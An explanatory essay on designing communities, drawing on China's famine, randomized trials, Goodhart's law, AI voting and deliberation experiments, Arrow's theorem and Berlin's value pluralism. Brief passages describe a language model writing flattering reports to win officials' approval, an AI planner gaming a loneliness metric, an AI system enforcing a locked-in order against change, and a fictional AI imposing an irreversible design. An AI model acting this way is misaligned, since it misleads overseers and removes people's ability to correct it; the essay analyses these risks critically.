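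Meng and colleagues blame the way the state set its quotas. The state fixed each region's delivery in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from more productive regions. They illustrate the effect with an example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. Every harvest falls by 20% one year in five. The planners try to give all three places the same amount on average.

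| Tons of food | Region A (better land) | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 |

After a poor harvest, the region with better land goes hungry because it has lost more grain and still owes the same quota. The city receives its usual 134 tons. The two regions have grown 336 tons between them, so each of the three places could have had 112 tons if officials had adjusted the quotas.

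This matches the records, which show that provinces producing more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. Meng and colleagues calculate that the rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths.

In *Great Leap into Famine*, the economic historian Ó Gráda (2011) gives two reasons for caution. If the harvest figures still contain some of the old exaggeration, or refer to unhusked grain, the countryside had much less food to spare. He also finds that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that productive regions suffered most. Both patterns could hold if much of the good grain land was in poor provinces. Meng and colleagues partly avoid the problem of false harvest figures by estimating production from weather, soil and population, and they find a similar pattern.

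The grain quotas were rigid in order to discourage false reporting. Local leaders hid grain to keep it and reported grain that didn't exist to win promotion, and a quota that ignored their latest reports gave them less reason to do either. The central government therefore had to choose between reports that might be false and figures that were out of date, and during the Great Leap Forward it suffered from both problems.

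### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew from what officials did with the grain. Provincial officials could sell some of it back to hungry villages, and by 1959 they were selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government decided how much grain to move between provinces, and it did not systematically favour the worst-hit ones until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and the central government largely did not.

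The same figures are also consistent with a central government that knew and still put the cities and exports first. Peng had warned of the danger, so at least some leaders had heard of it. But disbelief and indifference would both have been harder to maintain if anyone had been free to publish the facts.

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda puts specialist demographers' estimates at 18 to 32.5 million. Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the three-year toll by roughly two million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who arrived at 45 million, assumed a normal rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda considers implausibly low for a country where the rate had been about 25 a decade earlier. Reviewing *Tombstone* in the London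 Review of Books, James C. Scott calls Dikötter's figure "not preposterous", though about 10 million above most experts' estimates.

The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He points out that the policies behind China's famine went uncorrected for three years because the country had no opposition parties or independent newspapers to attack them. India was in many ways doing worse economically but has not had such a famine since independence. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges Sen's claim with the case of Bihar in democratic India in 1966–67. Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends on what counts as "substantial", but the crisis there did not approach the scale of China's famine.

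Sen's argument works best for disasters that are easy to see, and he calls famine the easiest case. Starving people make a powerful news story. A design that left children slightly lonelier each year might never make the front page, so better measurement could supplement a free press in such cases.

### A trial across 6,000 communities

A government that wanted accurate figures could now use satellite estimates of the harvest instead of relying on false or outdated reports. But if Meng and colleagues are right, more than half the deaths had other causes and would have occurred even with completely flexible quotas.

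Measurement also allows a city to run trials. Suppose the invented city has marked out its 6,000 communities and wants to test a package of shared meals, childcare and repairs. It picks 3,000 communities at random to adopt the whole package and leaves the other 3,000 alone. Software interviews residents every month. Because the selection was random, a lasting difference between the two halves is probably due to the package, even if a recession or an epidemic affects the city during the trial.

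With so many communities, the city could detect very small effects. If *σ* is the standard deviation of an outcome between communities and *n* is the number in each half, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the share of lonely residents varies between communities with a standard deviation of five percentage points, 3,000 communities in each half are enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points. With ten in each half, the difference would have to be more than six points to be detected.

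This design partly answers the objection that some reforms work only as a whole. Each of the 3,000 communities gets the entire package, so the trial is utopian within a community and piecemeal across the city. But it can't test a reform that everyone has to adopt at once, such as a new currency or property system.

The changes would also have some effect on the communities left alone. If a resident's 150 acquaintances live all over the city, about 75 of them are in communities that have changed, and some may now be too busy with communal repairs to see her. The city could reduce such effects by changing whole districts, but if it had 60 districts, it would be comparing 30 with 30, and the results would be much less precise.

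Software that can examine every subgroup will also find effects that aren't there. Among 200 subgroups that the package does not affect, about ten will show a statistically significant effect at the 5% level by chance. The planners should therefore state in advance which results would make them stop. Otherwise they could keep a failing package going by pointing to the few groups it seemed to help.

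### Results that take a generation

Some results would come too late to be much use. In the 1990s the American experiment Moving to Opportunity offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Early follow-ups found little effect on earnings. But in 2015, when the youngest children had reached their twenties, the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues reported that those who moved before the age of 13 were earning considerably more. A planner who had stopped the programme after five years would have abandoned something that worked, and a harmful design could look harmless for just as long.

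A city could keep its trial going for 25 years, but the two halves would become harder to compare. If 5% of households moved each year at random, only about 28% would still be in their original homes after 25 years. Researchers could follow the people who left, but many would have spent most of those years under the other arrangement. And if officials came to favour the reform or doubt it during the trial, they would still have to keep 450,000 people under the arrangement they thought was worse.

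Planners who can't wait have to rely on early signs, such as school attendance or how many neighbours a resident can name. Once a community's funding depends on such a sign, its leaders will learn to produce it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. China's village officials did this with grain yields. Automated reporting won't necessarily help, because a language model trained to write summaries that officials approve of is rewarded for pleasing them, much as an ambitious county secretary is. Someone who doesn't answer to the planners needs to check the model's reports against the original records.

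### When the design shapes the judges

Even honest and prompt answers can mislead a planner if the design has changed what people want. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A girl who grows up in a community where daughters look after elderly relatives may say at 20 that she never wanted to study, and the monthly interview would record her as satisfied.

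Comparing the changed communities with the 3,000 unchanged ones doesn't solve this problem. If residents of the changed communities report being happier, their lives may be better or they may have learned to expect less, and the scores would be the same either way. Popper's worry about moulding applies here, since planners could raise satisfaction by changing the residents instead of the design.

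However, planners can't simply disregard contented people. Every upbringing shapes what a person wants, including one in a community that nobody designed, so the girl's cousin across town also has ambitions shaped by her upbringing. An official who could dismiss any satisfied resident as brainwashed could justify overruling anyone.

Sen offers a better test. He argues that we can't take people's preferences as given without asking whether they were free to discuss and criticise the alternatives. In the Indian state of Kerala, the fertility rate fell without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9. Sen credits women's literacy and years of public debate about the effects of large families. People's wishes changed after they heard arguments they were free to reject.

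In the city's trial, the girl could spend some months in an unchanged community, meet women who had studied, and then answer the question again. If she still preferred her old life, her answer would carry more weight. The test is imperfect, because a few months may not undo the effects of 20 years, and missing her family may affect her answer. It also works only while some communities remain different and she has a real chance to leave.

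### How an order could become permanent

Lock-in would make all of these mistakes worse, because people could find them and still be unable to correct them. Popper thought Plato wanted lock-in. He read the *Republic* as describing a rigid class society that would stop all political change, because Plato believed that change meant decay. Critics accused Popper of treating Plato unfairly, but later rulers clearly did want to stop political change.

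Plato's rulers would have had to train successors, who would have had ideas of their own. An AI system doesn't grow old, and its operators can copy it exactly. If a government gave such a system control of policing and administration, with instructions to preserve the social order and prevent anyone from changing those instructions, it could keep enforcing the founders' wishes long after their deaths.

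Lock-in could also happen because events moved too fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Societies would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, without the usual time to try something and learn from it over a lifetime. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, they note, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that pace, the results of the city's 25-year trial would describe a way of life that had long since disappeared. Their forecast depends on AI research continuing to accelerate and may prove much too fast, but even a milder acceleration would leave less time to correct a mistake.

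A society might also lose the ability to notice its mistakes without anyone seizing power. Developers train language models on what people write, people take advice from the models, and developers train the next models on what people write after that. A simple calculation shows what could happen. Each user *i* has a belief $b_i$, the model gives everyone the average belief $\bar b$, and each user moves a fraction *a* of the way towards it:

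$$b_i' = (1-a)\,b_i + a\,\bar b$$

If *a* is one tenth and the developers retrain the model after every round, the differences between users shrink to 12% of their original size after 20 rounds. The average doesn't move, so if it was wrong at the start, nearly everyone ends up with the same mistake. Users who also learned from their own experience could gradually correct it. If each round of experience moved everyone 5% of the remaining distance towards the truth, about a third of the original error would be left after 20 rounds.

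Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using simulated users and records of real ChatGPT conversations. In the real conversations, the variety of ideas dropped after new versions of the model came out. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks.

In *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, Takahashi (2026) describes differences in outlook as "distributed error detection", because one person may notice a safety risk where another sees a violation of rights. If a single outlook takes over, the errors that can't be seen from it drop out of public attention. The argument is theoretical and Takahashi offers no experiment or data, but China in 1959 is a fair illustration, because many people could see that the harvest was failing but only one outlook was safe to express.

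Sceptics can reply that no social order has proved permanent. Sparta fell, Ceaușescu's plan for Romania's villages ended with him, and the Soviet Union lasted about seven decades. Popper had a more general reason to doubt that anyone could stop social change. What people know affects how they behave, and nobody can predict what people will know in the future, so no designer can prepare for everything. He also thought that institutions never fully control the people in them. An AI system built to preserve today's order would have to cope with rival states, worn-out hardware and discoveries its makers had not imagined.

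This record is good evidence that lock-in isn't certain, but weaker evidence that it's impossible, because past orders often fell for reasons that AI might remove, such as a disputed succession or soldiers who refused to fire. An order can also do great harm without lasting forever. Someone born in Russia in 1920 could have lived to 70 without seeing the end of the Soviet Union.

An easy precaution would be for the city to give its plan an expiry date. The design would end unless the communities voted every ten years to renew it, and the planners would have no power to cancel the vote. The 3,000 unchanged communities would be useful here too, since their residents would still know how to live without the design.

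## Choosing what a design should aim at

Residents who vote every ten years on whether to renew a plan have to judge whether it has worked, and they may disagree about what it was for. A software planner has to be given a goal before it can start, because it compares possible designs by an objective function, the quantity its operators want to maximise. In the flower game, this was the total that players kept. People in a real community want several things at once, so the function has to combine them.

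### How the weights decide

Suppose a planner has two designs for a community. Design A scores 9 out of 10 for belonging and 4 for freedom, while design B scores 5 and 7. If belonging has a weight of *w* and freedom has the rest, the totals are

$$A = 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w, \qquad B = 5w + 7(1-w) = 7 - 2w$$

A wins if *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and B wins if it is below. With equal weights, A wins by 6.5 to 6. If the weights are 0.4 for belonging and 0.6 for freedom, B wins by 6.2 to 6, even though the designs and the residents are the same. Better data would make the scores more accurate but wouldn't determine how much each one should count.

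An official could also change the result without adjusting the weights. If she scored freedom out of 20 instead of 10, the freedom scores would double to 8 and 14, and B would win with equal weights.

The form of the function also affects which design wins. A third design, C, scores 7 for belonging and 5.3 for freedom. If the planner adds weighted scores, either A or B beats C whatever the weights. If the planner instead multiplies the two scores, which favours balanced designs, C wins with 37.1, against 36 for A and 35 for B.

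The "AI Economist", a planner that learned to set taxes for simulated workers, used a function of this kind. It maximised productivity multiplied by equality (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025, *Deep mechanism design*). This treats a 10% rise in equality as worth the same as a 10% rise in productivity, which is a political judgement even though the function has no visible weights.

People can debate such judgements in public. In the early 2000s, Americans raised objections to the system for allocating donated kidneys, which counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts, patients and advocates worked out a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years, even though everyone presumably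 agreed that the aim was to help people who needed kidneys. Planners of a community could not count on that much agreement on its aim.

### Goodhart's law

Planners can't observe belonging directly, so they need a substitute, such as the share of residents who report feeling lonely. That figure is subject to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control.

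Suppose the invented city funds each of its 6,000 communities according to how few residents report being lonely. A community could lower the number by helping neighbours get to know each other, but also by holding the survey just after the summer party, encouraging its loneliest members to leave, or making loneliness so embarrassing that nobody admits to it. An AI planner might find similar shortcuts without intending to cheat, because it tries many options and keeps whatever lowers the number. For example, it might give every resident a chatbot that calls each evening. Residents might then honestly report feeling less lonely while seeing less of one another. Whether this is a success depends on whether the city wanted people to feel less lonely or to have neighbours who would notice if they stopped eating.

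The measure can mislead planners even if nobody takes a shortcut. Suppose half of the variation in reported loneliness between communities reflects real differences and the other half is chance. Communities that score ten points better than average would then typically be only about five points better. A planner that copied the best-scoring communities would be choosing them partly because of chance.

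A goal can also change as it passes from one organisation to another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who joins a social platform because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system measures her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. All these figures could rise while she loses touch with her friends. Tracking several measures would make this easier to notice, but the planner would again have to decide how to weight them.

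### A goal met almost correctly

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009) is about a very powerful AI whose goal is nearly right. Its programmer wants people to be happy and gives it 107 precautions, including rules against lying and against tampering with people's minds. The AI stops people ageing and prevents lethal violence. It then concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which the precautions rule out, so it sends the men to one planet and the women to another and creates new partners for them. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up near a beautiful stranger and learns that he will not see his wife or daughter for a very long time.

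Grass protests, but the AI can predict all of his arguments. It even knows how people would have programmed it if they had foreseen the result, but it has no goal that would make it act on this knowledge. Better information about what people want would therefore not have saved his marriage. One precaution does work, and the AI shuts down almost immediately, when 90% of humanity wants it dead. However, the new arrangement stays in place because the programmer provided no way to reverse it.

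A story isn't evidence of how a real AI system would behave, and some readers pointed out that this one ignores gay people and friendships between men and women. Others defended the new world as good enough, or even as a great improvement on the present. Yudkowsky had meant it as a failure, and he wondered in the comments how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected that some of the defenders were just being contrary. But if even a few were sincere, designers can't assume that everyone will recognise a bad outcome.

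### Letting people vote

Designers could avoid choosing the goal themselves by training a planner to win votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each group of four, one player received ten coins a round and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the condition. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

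As in the flower game, the planner trained on imitations of human players, but this time it was rewarded for winning their votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
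| Libertarian | 1.6 times what each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of her own coins that each player put in | 54.5% |

The AI planner's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one. A player who gave all four of her coins could receive more than someone who gave five out of ten. But players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the planner's rule did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian one. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but about 62% of voters preferred the planner's rule.

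Majority voting can leave a minority with a rule it dislikes. Whenever the starting amounts were unequal, most of the richer players preferred the libertarian rule to the AI's, but the poorer players outnumbered them three to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the planner's objective, but someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly.

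The richer players had some protection because the others needed their coins. The researchers trained a second planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When human groups played under this planner, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the first planner's rule. A minority whose contribution nobody needed would not have this protection.

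The players' votes also decided little, because the researchers had already chosen the game, the rival rules and majority voting. They advertised the game to online workers in the UK and the USA. They say their results don't support government by AI, and they see the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could consider.

### Arrow's theorem

Voting is harder when there are more than two options. Suppose three households can afford only one shared facility and rank the possibilities like this:

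| Household | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Kitchen | Garden | Workshop |
| Baker | Garden | Workshop | Kitchen |
| Costa | Workshop | Kitchen | Garden |

Two of three households prefer the kitchen to the garden, two prefer the garden to the workshop, and two prefer the workshop to the kitchen. Whatever they build, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

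In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that could turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers the kitchen to the garden, the group should too. The group's order of those two should depend only on how people rank them against each other, not on what they think of the workshop. No one person's ranking should always become the group's. Arrow showed that no such rule exists.

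A faster computer can't overcome this result, because it is a matter of logic. But voting can still work, since a rule may fail only for certain combinations of rankings, and a particular community may not have one of them. For example, when Koster and colleagues had their simulated players vote on a large set of hand-written rules, two at a time, the liberal egalitarian rule was a stable winner.

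Arrow's theorem also assumes that the planner knows only how people rank the options. If Ahmed would love a kitchen and the other two households care very little, a planner could take that into account, but it would have to compare one person's wishes with another's. As Tessler and colleagues point out, people could also gain by exaggerating how much they care. People can misreport rankings too, and Tacchetti and colleagues note that such strategic voting is unavoidable unless designers accept other defects, such as a dictator or a restricted set of options.

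### Finding a statement people can agree on

A vote counts the opinions people already have, but they may change their minds after hearing one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion.

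In groups of about five, each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as ballots and shows the group the top-ranked drafts. Members rank those drafts, write criticisms of the winner, and then vote on revised versions. Because the system combines rankings, Arrow's theorem also applies to it. The team chose a voting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but no method could have met all of Arrow's conditions.

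To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be trained, and promised a bonus, to write statements. People preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In three larger experiments without human mediators, groups moved closer to agreement, as the larger side's lead over the smaller on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. Merely reading one another's opinions had no such effect. But views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation itself may matter more than whether an AI does it.

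The system treated minorities better than a simple vote would. They made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), by Palomo Hernández, criticises the system for overvaluing agreement and never letting participants talk to each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues can partly answer this, since a group statement can describe remaining disagreement. But they accept that private mediation gives people less chance to build relationships, which would be a serious loss for anyone trying to create a community.

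Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model proposed the questions and the designers removed some of them. The designers wanted to avoid offensive comments, which is reasonable in an experiment. But in a planned community, officials could ask residents which meals to share without ever asking whether they want to be there.

Participants may also trust the system without understanding the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues describe an earlier version of the system that researchers could set to count everyone's preferences equally or to consider only the person who disagreed most. The same five opinions could produce a different winner under each setting.

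The same article warns that the model may misread people who struggle to express themselves or don't write standard English. It also suggests a way to include more people. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would combine the tables' statements in stages. Residents could check each stage, but a view held by one person in ten might have only one supporter at each table. If the tables' statements left it out, nobody at the later stages would know that 100 people held it.

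*Habermolt* (2026) notes that people also have to keep reading and writing for as long as the discussion continues, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the quality of conversation was comparable to human deliberation, but the agents began with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's usually move closer together. Representatives that knew a lot about a real person might do better, but giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

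A newer trial keeps people in the discussion and uses AI to assist them. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 400 Finnish university students in spring 2026. The experiment separately varies whether AI helps participants learn about the topic and whether it helps combine their views, and measures their knowledge, attitudes and trust.

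### Asking why people want something

A ranking records what someone prefers but leaves out why. Edelman and colleagues argue that this makes preferences a poor guide to what people care about. If a woman puts her career before her friends, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. If she scrolls through a feed for three hours because she is addicted, a system that learns from her choices will treat the feed as something she values. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings leave out the reasons the two groups could have discussed.

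Written principles can include reasons, but the same researchers think plain text gives an AI too little guidance. One public exercise produced the principle that an AI should be fun, which could mean almost anything. People also contribute slogans like "family values", which may express a carefully considered position or just loyalty to a political side.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which place some limits on what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other. In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive, and leaves out considerations that matter to them only as a means to something else. People who disagree about abortion might still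 agree on some of the considerations that remain. A planner concerned about loneliness could ask residents what they look for in a friendship and learn more than it would from a single score.

The method collects what people care about instead of counting votes for an outcome, but it may misrepresent people whose values don't fit its format. Edelman and colleagues say they do not want to impose one vision of a good life, but they still have to decide what counts as a value. They treat a demand to follow biblical teachings as a blanket ideological statement, but a devout woman may value obedience to the Bible itself. One version of their approach excludes acquiring wealth because it is only a means to something else, and a resident who grew up poor might disagree. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", so there is little evidence yet of how often such problems would arise.

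Whoever pays for a consultation can influence its methods. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the project rested on shared but rarely stated assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A city could follow this advice by letting residents choose the method as well as answer the questions, although they would need a method for making that choice too.

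Knowing people's reasons can sometimes settle a conflict. Edelman and colleagues suggest that people torn between honesty and tact might find a broader value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first. Residents choosing between designs A and B might also find a broader value behind belonging and freedom. But if no common scale can measure belonging and freedom, and residents find no such value, someone still has to choose.

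## Value pluralism and whether it rules out a single design

Isaiah Berlin thought that people would always face choices like this, however much their planners knew. In his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, he attacked the belief that all good things must fit together in the end. If he was right, a planner who searches for the one best way to organise a community is looking for something that doesn't exist. That would be a serious objection to giving 6,000 communities the same design, though it is less clear that it would rule out central design altogether.

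### Berlin's argument

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin starts from the ordinary experience that people value liberty, equality, justice, mercy and public order, but keep finding that more of one means less of another. In a later essay, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he writes that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", meaning that a society has to restrain the strong to protect the weak.

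Berlin called the idea of a society with every good in full "conceptually incoherent". A judge, for example, cannot give a thief exactly the sentence he deserves and also, out of mercy, a lighter one. Many people would accept that no society has every good in full but blame a shortage of money or intelligence, yet no amount of wealth or computing power would let the judge do both.

Other conflicts are less strict. A close community may be hard to leave because homes elsewhere are expensive, and a planner who built cheaper ones could increase freedom without making the community's members less close. First Things' *The One and the Many* points out that Berlin occasionally limited his claim to life on earth but usually wrote as if perfect harmony were impossible anywhere. Only the claim about life on earth matters to a planner, who should still check whether better design could reduce a particular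 conflict.

Berlin called his opponents monists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, monists believe that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Anyone who uses an AI system to find the best social order, and intends to apply the result to everyone, assumes something like all three.

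He also thought monism was dangerous. If a perfect society were possible, almost any sacrifice to reach it would seem justified, and he believed that certainty about this had reassured some of history's worst persecutors. Even if he was right about the danger, that doesn't show that monism is false, and a monist could be cautious about what the true answer is and patient about reaching it.

Berlin thought governments were often right to limit liberty, for example by making children go to school or restraining the rich. He advised avoiding extreme suffering first and then looking for compromises, which would have to change as circumstances did.

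### Relativism and reasonable disagreement

Critics have often accused Berlin of relativism. His example of a relativist was someone who says that he likes his coffee white, you like yours black, and there is nothing more to discuss. Such a person could say the same about human sacrifice. Berlin thought that people everywhere share a core of values, which is why they can recognise slavery and the Nazi gas chambers as wrong. A pluralist can therefore reject many social orders outright, but can't rank all the others from best to worst.

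According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what Berlin meant when he called values objective. He might have meant that people actually hold them, or that human nature makes certain things good for people. The difference matters if a designer can change what people want. If a designer taught everyone to stop caring about liberty, liberty would no longer be a value on the first reading, but on the second the residents would have lost something good, even though they would not miss it.

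Pluralism also differs from disagreement. If two residents disagree about whether a shared kitchen saves money, one of them is wrong, and a few months of bills will probably show which. The conflicts Berlin described can occur within one person who has made no mistake. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who needed him. Even if everyone the student knew had agreed that he should go, leaving would still have deprived his mother of his help.

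The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people will keep disagreeing about how to live, even if they are sensible and argue in good faith, because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people have had different experiences. He concluded that only oppression could keep a whole society committed to a single view of the good life.

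Rawls took no position on whether one of those views was true, so a monist can accept his argument. A planner therefore can't answer it by refuting Berlin, because some reasonable people in every generation would oppose even a design based on the correct view of life.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

When people can't decide which of two options is better, the options may not be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Now suppose the legal career improves a little, perhaps with a salary £500 higher. If the two careers had been equally good, the law would now be the better choice. But most people who couldn't decide before would still be unable to.

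The general argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equal to it. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, although some use the word more loosely.

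The same thing could happen with two designs for a community, one offering more belonging and the other more freedom. If a resident can't choose between them, adding a few benches to the first probably won't help her decide.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative, and their work is so different that it would be odd to call them equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one up to Michelangelo. She thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, he is also comparable with the next, so he must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. She says the two are "on a par", a fourth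 relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that her argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". In a famous puzzle, removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains obviously does. Small steps along the line of sculptors might mislead us in the same way.

### Whether we are only uncertain

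Another reply is that one career is better, but we don't know which. Suppose the legal career is worth 70 points and the musical one 75, but nobody can detect a difference of less than ten points. Raising the legal career to 71 would make no noticeable difference. The person choosing would feel as Raz describes, even though the musical career is better. On this view, the first premise of the argument is false, and people believe it because they mistake their ignorance for a fact about the careers.

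Some philosophers blame vague language instead. "Better", like "bald", may have no sharp boundary. Counting the hairs of a borderline bald man won't settle whether he is bald, and it might likewise be neither true nor false that the law is the better career.

Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the small-improvement argument assumes that if A+ is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A+ is better than B. Someone who is more confident that one of any two options must be better, or the two must be equal, could reject that assumption instead. The example alone doesn't show which of the two principles to give up.

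This dispute remains open, but its outcome matters to anyone hoping for a very intelligent planner. If one design is better and people don't know which, a wiser mind might find out. If the designs are on a par, can't be compared, or "better" is too vague to settle the comparison, there would be no ranking for even a very intelligent planner to discover.

### What a planner could do without a ranking

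An objective function assigns every design a number, so any two designs are either ranked or exactly tied, and the smallest improvement to either one breaks a tie. Such a function can't represent the choice between the lawyer and the clarinettist. Chang notes that the standard utility functions of economics have the same problem.

However, planners don't have to use a single set of weights. In the earlier example, design A scores 9 for belonging and 4 for freedom, while B scores 5 and 7. Suppose residents consider any weight for belonging from 0.3 to 0.6 reasonable, with the rest going to freedom. The planners also have a design A+, identical to A except for a freedom score of 4.2.

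| Weight given to belonging | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.50 | 5.64 | 6.40 |
| 0.6 | 7.00 | 7.08 | 5.80 |

A+ beats A across the whole range of reasonable weights, but B beats both at one end of the range and loses to both at the other. Raz's example has the same pattern. The software can reject A, along with any design that scores worse than A on both counts, and then report that the reasonable weights don't determine whether A+ or B is better. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable, but that is easier than agreeing on a single weight.

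Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify choosing A+ or B in this situation. Some think a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as every alternative. Sen has defended a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative is better. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, also argues that people can justifiably choose between options they can't compare.

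If that is right, incommensurability, which people often use to argue against planners, lets them defend a wider range of designs. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* makes this point about medical care, where decision makers who accept more incommensurability begin with more justified options.

That freedom could leave a city worse off. A city living under A+ could switch to B, since B is not worse than A+. Some years later it could switch from B to A, since A is not worse than B. Each decision would be defensible, but the city would end up with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with.

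The philosopher John Broome answers that a city that chose B over A+ had in effect already chosen B over A, and should keep to that decision unless it now rejects it. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can give themselves a new reason to stay with one by committing to it. If she is right, residents have a reason to make the choice themselves, since a planner can't make that commitment for them.

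### From pluralism to liberty

Berlin thought pluralism supported liberty because it removes one excuse rulers often give for using force, which is that people would otherwise choose wrongly. If a quiet religious life and an adventurous secular one both serve genuine values, there may be no wrong choice to prevent. Berlin also believed that making such choices is part of what makes someone a person, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that belief does not follow from pluralism.

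The political theorists William Galston and George Crowder developed fuller versions of the argument, including in two books from 2002 that *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* discusses. According to *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, which rejects Galston's argument, he reasons that because there are many incommensurable goods, people should be free to live as they choose unless they harm others in certain ways.

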